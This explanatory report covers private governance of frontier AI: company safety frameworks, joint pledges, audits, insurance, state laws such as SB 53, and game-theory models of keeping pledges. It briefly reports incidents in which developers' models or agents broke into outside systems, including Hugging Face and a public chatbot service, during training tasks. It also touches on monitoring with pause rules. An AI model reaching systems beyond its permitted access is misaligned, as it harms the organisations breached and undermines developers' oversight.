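# Private governance of frontier AI: company commitments, standards, audits and contracts

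## What private governance is and why a company would obey it

Private governance is a system in which private parties make, check or enforce the rules for an industry, with the state either uninvolved or in the background. These parties include the companies themselves, their trade associations, auditors, insurers and customers. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence (AI). Private bodies write rules for financial reporting and carbon accounting, and they set the conditions for labelling timber, fish or farm produce as sustainable. In frontier AI, the part of the field that builds the most capable models, private governance includes companies' own safety policies, joint pledges, technical standards, outside audits and contract terms.

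Grabs, Auld and Cashore, in *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection*, define private governance systems by three features. Nongovernmental actors write the rules, the same actors or third parties monitor and enforce them, and companies that comply receive a benefit, such as a better reputation, access to a market, a better price or easier finance. The benefit is part of the definition because a private body usually cannot force companies to comply, so it has to give them a reason to, and a company that does not value the benefit can refuse. Grabs and colleagues also report that scholars looking at the same evidence disagree widely about which problems private governance can solve, so calling a system private governance does not show how well it works.

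### Three tasks, and who performs them

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Ball (2025) describes governing as setting rules for the use of systems and resources, enforcing them, settling disputes about how they apply and holding violators to account. For most purposes this involves three tasks: writing the rules, checking whether a company's conduct meets them, and imposing consequences when it does not.

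Governance arrangements differ in who writes, monitors and enforces the rules. In self-regulation, the regulated companies write and apply the rules themselves. In a contract, two parties agree on terms, monitor each other and can go to court. In third-party certification, an outside body formally states that a company or product meets a standard. In co-regulation, private bodies regulate under powers or supervision that the law provides, as with SB 813, a California measure on private auditors of AI. In public regulation, the state writes, monitors and enforces the rules itself.

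| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who imposes consequences | Example from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The companies | The companies | The companies | A safety framework (a published policy that ties safeguards to model capabilities) that a developer adopts voluntarily |
| Contract | The contracting parties | The contracting parties | Either party, by ending the deal or suing | A purchase agreement that obliges a developer to report security incidents to its customer |
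| Third-party certification | A standards body | An outside certifier | The certifier, by withdrawing the certificate, and buyers, by leaving | A certificate that a developer's management of AI meets a standard of the International Organization for Standardization |
| Co-regulation | Private bodies, within legal limits | Private bodies, under state supervision | Private bodies and the state | Auditors whom California designates under SB 813 |
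| Public regulation | The state | The state | The state | The duties of model providers under the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI |

The same document can move from one row to another. A safety framework is self-regulation as long as the company may drop it at will. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, leaves the content of the framework to the developer but requires the developer to follow what it has published. This makes the framework part of a co-regulatory scheme.

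The older literature uses these terms more loosely. *Decentring Regulation* (Black 2001) collects many meanings of "self-regulation", one broad enough to include delegated legislation on which the industry had only been consulted. Black herself classifies self-regulation by government's role. It is mandated when government requires an industry group to make and enforce norms within a government framework, and sanctioned when government approves rules the group has written. It is coerced when the industry acts because government threatens a statute, and voluntary when government has no part in it. In the table, mandated and sanctioned schemes fall under co-regulation, and voluntary ones under self-regulation. Coerced schemes are harder to place because private bodies perform all three tasks but do so in response to a government threat. Some scholars also count contracts as self-regulation,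 because the parties write their own rules and monitor each other. Black records the objection that a court has the final say on what the terms mean, which is a good reason to give contracts their own row.

Whoever holds the third task needs a way to increase pressure gradually. In *Smart Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) describe enforcement as a pyramid that starts with persuasion and warning letters and ends with the loss of a licence. The pyramid has three faces, for government, industry itself and third parties, and they argue that pressure can increase on each. Their example of a third party is the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for sustainably managed forests. A certifier can issue a warning, then suspend its mark and finally withdraw it, but it cannot send anyone to prison.

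### Frontier developers and what outsiders cannot see

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a handful exist. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge of September 2026 on internal controls and outside audits. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York's law defines a large frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and had revenue of more than $500 million, including affiliates, in the preceding calendar year. California's law uses the same two thresholds.

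Ball concentrates on these firms because new and dangerous capabilities are most likely to appear there first, their small number makes them easier to monitor under the law, and other companies tend to copy their practices. He would rather attach rules to the company than to the model, because a threshold based on computing operations quickly becomes outdated. Singer and Phillips-Robins gave an example in October 2025: the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although United States government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

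Outsiders know less than the developer about nearly everything that a rule would have to cover. Ball points out that developers change their models almost weekly, sometimes without announcement, so an outside test describes a version that may soon be out of date. Outsiders also lack the training records that show exactly which developers a law covers. When SB 53 passed, Singer and Phillips-Robins had to rely on outside analysts' estimates of which models crossed its threshold. Internal use is even harder to see, because a company can use a model internally before the public hears of it, or without ever releasing it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state periodic assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and to publish reports on the models they release, but they may redact the published reports to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national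 security.

Public authorities start from much the same position. The European Union's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models (models fit for many different tasks) on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office used this power three weeks later to send providers formal questions. In October the European Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report citing unnamed sources of the news agency Bloomberg, the Commission asked, among other things, whether the incidents had affected any organisation based in the EU. If the account is right, the Commission had the power to fine the companies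 but was still asking them whom the incidents had affected.

Black argues that no single actor holds all the knowledge that a complex problem requires, and frontier AI fits her description well. Ball notes that researchers do not fully understand how these systems work or how to control them. Useful knowledge is also scattered among rival companies, which risk breaking competition law if they share it directly, so he sees a role for a public or private intermediary. An auditor with full access to a developer's files would therefore learn what the developer knows, but that may not be enough to establish whether the model is safe.

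### Reasons to obey a rule that no state enforces

Reputation is the most general motive. A developer sells to people who cannot inspect the product, and a scandal can destroy trust that is slow to rebuild. But a company's reputation depends only on what the public learns. The White House Accord, for instance, does not require signatories to publish their auditors' reports, according to an analysis in the National Law Review, and a bad report that nobody outside the company reads does it little harm.

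Large customers are better placed than the public because they can ask for evidence before they sign a contract. A bank that builds its services on a model may demand test results, notice of incidents or a certificate, and can take its business elsewhere if it gets none. Governments are customers too, and Grabs and colleagues name public procurement as one way states have supported private rules. But a customer's demands are narrower than the public's needs. The bank cares whether the model leaks its data, but may care much less about dangers to strangers.

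People who have no contract with a developer can still sue it in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can seek compensation, and tort liability is the duty to pay it. In a claim for negligence, the most common kind, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the damage. Private rules matter to such claims because a court deciding what a careful developer would have done may look at what other developers do. Ball's proposal relies on developers' fear of these suits. Developers who opt in to oversight by a private body, and meet a heightened standard of care, would be protected from tort liability when users misuse their models. The offer is attractive only if the liability is a real threat, and there are reasons to doubt how large that threat is. A claim comes after the harm, the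 harm often involves a user's wrongdoing as well as the developer's, and a company can't pay more than it owns, which in a catastrophe might be a small part of the damage.

A developer can insure against the same risk by paying a regular premium. Because the insurer will have to pay for the developer's accidents, it has a reason to ask about safeguards, and if they are weak it can charge more, exclude a type of loss or refuse cover. This puts pressure only on companies that need insurance, since a company rich enough to cover its own losses can go without it and avoid the insurer's conditions.

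Employees exert a different kind of pressure because they know when a test did not take place. They can object, resign or speak out. SB 53 requires large developers to set up anonymous reporting channels. It also protects some employees from retaliation, but Singer and Phillips-Robins note that this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

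The last motive is to forestall legislation, which is why companies take part in what Black calls coerced self-regulation. Its strength depends on how likely a statute looks. On 1 July 2025 the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The moratorium would have removed much of the threat of state legislation. That threat has since grown. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. However, a pledge that stalls a bill may not prevent an accident, and a company that behaves well only because a bill is pending can stop when the bill fails. The official Australian and British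 guides to regulation that Black reviewed advised against self-regulation for activities with particularly high risks.

### The compliance condition

All these motives can go into one inequality. Let G be what a company gains by skipping a safeguard, p the chance that someone exposes the omission, and L the loss that the company then suffers. A company that weighs only costs complies when

p × L > G.

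Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 10 by skipping a round of tests and loses 50 if it is exposed. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is 2.5, so the company skips the tests. If the chance is 40%, the expected loss is 20, so it runs them. The company switches when the chance of exposure passes G/L, the gain divided by the loss, which is 20% here. At a 5% chance of exposure, the loss would have to exceed 200 for the company to run the tests, so even a heavy penalty may not deter a company when outsiders can see little of what it does.

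Audits raise p, because an auditor with access finds omissions that the public would miss. Contracts raise L, because a company that breaches one can lose the customer or have to pay a refund or damages. Neither helps much alone. An audit whose findings have no consequences raises p but leaves L near zero, and a severe penalty clause has little effect if the customer never learns of the breach. G also varies. The National Law Review mentions the enormous financial incentives that a company may have to release a model quickly even when tests leave risks unresolved, and those incentives are strongest when a rival is about to release first.

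Several sanctions can together secure compliance even when each is too weak to do so alone. If G is still 10, a company might face a 30% chance of losing customers worth 20, a 2% chance of damages of 100 and a 30% chance of a fine of 10. The expected losses are 6, 2 and 3, which total 11, so the company complies. Without any one of them, the total would be below 10 and the company would not comply. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. With a 40% chance of exposure, the maximum fine for one violation would outweigh the gain only if the gain were less than $400,000.

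The condition leaves out harm to others, because L counts only what the company loses. If a skipped test puts 1,000 of other people's property at risk and the company stands to lose 50, it decides on the basis of the 50, so it can follow the inequality perfectly and still provide far too little safety. The condition also treats the company as one person making one calculation. Black remarks that for a dealer in an investment bank, "self-regulation" comes from compliance officers and internal auditors, whose aims differ from the dealer's. A research team under pressure to finish may see the gain clearly and leave the legal department to consider the loss. Some people also keep a safeguard because they believe in it, whatever the value of p.

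### Public law in late 2026

Some of the penalties in L come from statutes. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which adds independent audits, take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision at the start of December 2026. At a debate in Washington that week, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate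 both doubted that Congress would enact such a law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

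## Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

A safety framework commits a developer to take stated precautions when its models reach stated capabilities. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, first proposed such documents under the name "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published one in 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, and developers borrow from one another. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that OpenAI's internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing risks.

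The companies' frameworks differ more in vocabulary than in design. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without extra protection may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Anthropic built the earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy around "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical.

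### One threshold from start to finish

A model has crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so its definition is worth examining in detail. The wording below comes from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, which was still in force when the model crossed the threshold.

OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability closely only if the route to harm is plausible and measurable, and the harm is severe, was not possible with older tools, and would be immediate or impossible to repair. Three areas meet these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, OpenAI worries that a single actor could use a model to break into military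 or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The company classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attacks today, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It classes a model as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

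OpenAI staff test a model's capabilities with automated evaluations, for which they set indicative scores in advance. A test may not reveal everything a model can do, so OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on its capabilities. Human specialists or outside evaluators can follow up with slower, more expensive studies. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which uses all the evidence to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold.

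The required safeguards depend on that judgement. For a High model, OpenAI requires strong security controls, protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against misalignment (the model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use. The framework lists no safeguards for a Critical model, but OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. The company said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

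OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and he can decide without the group. He or his delegate also appoints the group's members and chair. A board committee can review a decision, and the full board can reverse it. The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework, and the company's leadership decides on them, so the person the halt rule is supposed to restrain can also rewrite it.

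*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The critic was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones, and said that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The lack of a planned response became a practical problem in the summer of 2026.

### The first model rated Critical

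On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Three weeks earlier, the AI platform Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in that turned out to have been carried out by OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both developments as reasons for slowing down.

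During the slowdown, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Many tasks involving Astra stayed paused until engineers could move them to better isolated systems, while others continued because they already met the new requirements. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

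On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, making Astra the first model the company had designated Critical. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, objected because OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August and was planning to release Astra soon, but had not updated the framework to state what safeguards a Critical model needs. The campaign's report, which staff of two advocacy groups signed, described the measures for Astra, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, as improvised.

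Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on what "specified" means. The halt applies until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but the rule does not require the specification to appear in the framework, precede the model or pass an outside check. OpenAI could argue that the measures it announced in August and September were the specification. On that reading, a developer may write the standard after seeing the model that must meet it, which is the weakness the campaign complains about. OpenAI has a weaker defence on the promised update, because it had said it expected to revise the framework before reaching this point and did not.

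OpenAI acknowledged that the text was out of date. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), in August the company was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, and it stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI with recognising the problem but replied that a framework revised after a serious incident has not served its purpose. Who applies the framework is also disputed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported the disbanding of the preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

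By November OpenAI had added procedures that go beyond the 2025 text. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside release. It also mentions safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

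### A pledge dropped and several pauses made

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, of February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The publication Transformer also covered the change, in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

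Nine months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its newest model, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, or later if the company was not satisfied with safety progress by then. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said that no specific incident had prompted the decision. In the same essay, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

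Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind. This is weak evidence that caution does little commercial harm, because a single day's price also reflects other news and nobody yet knows whether a rival will use the time to overtake Anthropic.

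OpenAI had meanwhile made a broader pause, suspending the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that the pause hurt its competitive position and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The news site TechCrunch connected the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) reached a public chatbot service during a training task.

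These pauses are some evidence that companies will give up time for safety, but weaker evidence that the frameworks work. Anthropic delayed its training after it had dropped the pledge to pause, and OpenAI's longest stops followed incidents at least as much as thresholds. Each company chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume, and a rival deciding how careful to be could not have predicted those choices from the published frameworks.

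### A game between two companies

Game theory offers a simple picture of why rivals find it hard to believe a costly pledge. Suppose that two developers have each promised to hold back dangerous models until safeguards are ready. Each can keep the promise or drop it, with these invented payoffs:

| | Company B keeps | Company B drops |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A keeps** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
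| **Company A drops** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Company B keeps its promise, Company A gets 3 by keeping its own and 5 by dropping it. If B drops its promise, A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by dropping it. Dropping is better for A in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. The same is true for B, so both drop their promises and each gets 1, although each could have had 3. This can happen even if neither company is reckless and both sincerely prefer the outcome in which both keep their word.

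If a company that drops its promise must pay a penalty F, dropping it against a rival that keeps its own yields 5 − F, which is less than the 3 from keeping it once F exceeds 2. Against a rival that drops its promise, dropping yields 1 − F, which is less than the 0 from keeping once F exceeds 1. A penalty above 2 therefore makes keeping the promise the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty between 1 and 2, each company does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one keeps its promise and gets 0 while the other drops its promise and gets between 3 and 4 after the penalty. If a breach is detected only 40% of the time, the penalty must exceed 5 for its expected value to exceed 2.

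A company can also try to protect itself by promising to keep the safeguard only as long as its rival does. If both make this promise and each can see what the other does, neither gains by dropping the safeguard, even without a penalty, because the rival would follow and both would get 1 instead of 3. This depends on the chance q that the rival notices in time. A company that drops the safeguard gets 1 if the rival notices and 5 if it does not, for an average of 5 − 4q, which is less than 3 only when q is above one half. Repetition can also help if a breach ends cooperation for good. Keeping the promise is then the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above one half, but a developer that expects the next model to decide the race has little reason to think about later rounds.

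OpenAI's framework allows it to lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Because of the last requirement, two companies with the same clause could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The requirement to confirm is more of a problem, given that OpenAI made its own pause without knowing its rivals' standards.

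Anthropic's condition, as Semafor described it, concerns the size of its lead and applies more often. If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, the company may seldom have a lead it considers significant. A pledge to pause only when significantly ahead is easier to keep, but it gives a rival close behind no reason to slow down.

In early December 2026, OpenAI proposed common standards under which a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models passed a set level of capability. InfoCom reports that the aim is to keep companies from falling behind because they take more precautions. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores that OpenAI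 has published. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits.

Companies can also ask the government to impose the penalty. Amodei's November essay calls for a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. OpenAI proposed in June that Congress turn existing and pending state laws on frontier AI into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Such proposals may be self-serving in their details, but a company might sincerely want a law that binds it, because in the game a sufficient penalty on both players raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3, and neither can achieve this by restricting only itself.

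### When the law binds a company to its own text

California's SB 53 binds large developers to the catastrophic-risk frameworks they write themselves. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that does not follow its framework, though the penalty is limited. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, through cyberattacks or serious crimes by an unsupervised system, or through loss of control. The framework must cover internal use as well as public release, and developers must explain with each new model how they complied. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

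The legislature removed a requirement for outside audits from an earlier version of SB 53, and it left companies free to change their frameworks. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that a company that does so has thirty days to publish the new text with a justification. The game applies the penalty F to dropping a promise, whereas SB 53 penalizes breaking a promise that is still in the framework, so a developer that amends its framework first can drop the same safeguard without a fine. It would still face bad publicity, as Anthropic did in February.

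The law also gives a company a reason to be careful about what it puts in writing. An ambitious framework exposes its author to more fines than a modest one, and Not For Private Gain alleges that OpenAI responded to that incentive. In May 2026 the company published a separate document for legal purposes, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53 and as its public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The campaign calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The two texts compare as follows:

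| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Top cyber threshold | "Critical" | "Tier 3", in nearly the same words |
| Consequence of reaching it | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels; no express rule on halting development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with" third parties if it considers testing warranted and testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
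| Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models, judges thresholds and safeguards | Gives recommendations; the text refers to the Preparedness Framework for details |
| Models in internal use | Covers major internal agents, and Critical models during development | Mainly external deployment; internal use in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
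| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework | Inside it, with an approach still exploratory |
| Amendments | Decision by the company's leadership; review at least once a year | Material changes go to board bodies; public log of changes within 30 days |

The campaign is right about the halt rule, which matters most. Under the newer text, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development", which implies that one with unacceptable risk may not be. But OpenAI states outright only that it will not deploy such a model. The complaint about outside testing is weaker, because the older promise already had many conditions. In other ways, the newer framework goes further. It covers smaller disasters, adds manipulation to the risks it covers, and commits OpenAI to deciding every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need an update.

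When it released the newer document on 28 May, before the campaign's report appeared, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The newer document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal duties. The company has therefore kept the halt rule, but in a document that it does not designate as its framework under California law, and the state would probably find it harder to penalise a breach there. OpenAI's description and the campaign's can both be true. The law is flawed because it punishes a company for breaking promises without requiring it to make any in particular, which gives companies an incentive to leave commitments out of the designated framework. Legislators could remove that incentive by setting a minimum content, though they would then be writing part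 of the rules themselves.

### Deceptive promises

A promise made outside the statutory framework can still have legal consequences. SB 53 allows fines for false or misleading statements. At federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC has used this power against companies that broke their own published privacy policies. Penalties can take years. Facebook settled a case of this kind in 2011 without a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating the resulting order.

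The FTC would find it harder to bring a deception case over a safety framework than over a privacy policy. It would have to show that customers cared about a rule on halting development, for example, although most of them have never read it. Statements hedged with "we expect" or "may" are also hard to prove false. A company that announces a change before acting on it has probably deceived nobody. That would protect Anthropic's revision of February 2026, but it might not protect a developer that quietly ignored a framework still on its website.

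On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). An investigation lets the agency demand internal documents, which could show whether a company followed its framework on a particular day. The published text alone can't show that.

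## Joint pledges and industry bodies

A developer that fears being undercut can ask its rivals to make the same promise. When several companies sign one text, outsiders can compare them line by line instead of translating between each company's own terms, such as "High", "Tier 3" and "Critical Capability Level". Each signatory also has less reason to fear that caution will put it at a disadvantage, because its competitors have promised to take the same precautions. If the pledge obliges the companies to show one another their work, each is more likely to notice when another drops a safeguard. Companies need this information if their promises are conditional on what their rivals do.

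Joint pledges in AI have usually lacked a measurable test, a monitor and a penalty. Full compliance also becomes less likely as more companies sign. If each signatory has a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 53% for six companies and 19% for sixteen. This matters a great deal for a promise to hold back a dangerous model, because one company that releases it can undo the restraint of the rest. It matters little for a promise to publish a report, which is useful even if some signatories never do it.

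### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and the White House (2024) announced the following July that Apple had joined.

The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Their other commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images as such, report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change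 and cancer.

The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company whose next model matched the best existing one had promised nothing about it. The September version instead applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but no one was responsible for checking that they did.

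Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. The group was international and included Mistral from France, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each company chose its own level, so the pledge largely left the specific commitments to individual companies.

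The deadline had some effect, as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks in the weeks before the Paris summit. It is easy to check whether a company published a document by a set date, but hard to tell whether it has "empowered" its safety team, as the 2023 text required.

### Grading companies on their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators so that they could be checked. They scored all 16 signatories on evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator, agreeing 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled disagreements. Random scoring that awarded points at the same overall rate as the final scores would have produced agreement about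 half the time, so the commitments left a good deal to interpretation even when split into indicators.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest with 13%. Every company published what its models could do, which also helps to promote them. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The next weakest was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

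Some high scores mean little. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Wang and colleagues also credited any reasonable step, even if the company did other things that worked against the same goal. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with child-protection groups, while noting that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

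Low scores are ambiguous too. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. A company that scored zero may therefore have kept its promise without the public being able to confirm it. The scores also cannot show what the pledge changed, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, fit each company's role in the industry, and require a report on what each signatory did, for instance after six months.

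The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on what its reviewers think they should be doing, whether or not they promised to do it. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. For the summer edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire, up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A.

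| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The reviewers were harshest on "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for keeping control of systems that could threaten humanity as a whole, but their findings on frameworks bear more directly on joint pledges. Z.ai had published no framework by June 2026, two years after it signed the Seoul commitments, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which also signed in Seoul, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally,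 in some cases citing what competitors might do. It is hard to say whether any of them broke the Seoul commitments by doing so, because each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

The five companies that answered the questionnaire also took the top five places, so the index may partly reward openness towards the institute. One indicator explicitly covers answering the questionnaire, and another covers endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The seven reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a D was unanimous or the average of a B and several Fs. I trust the ranking at the top more than the exact grades, because Wang and colleagues also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google highest using a different method.

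### The White House Accord

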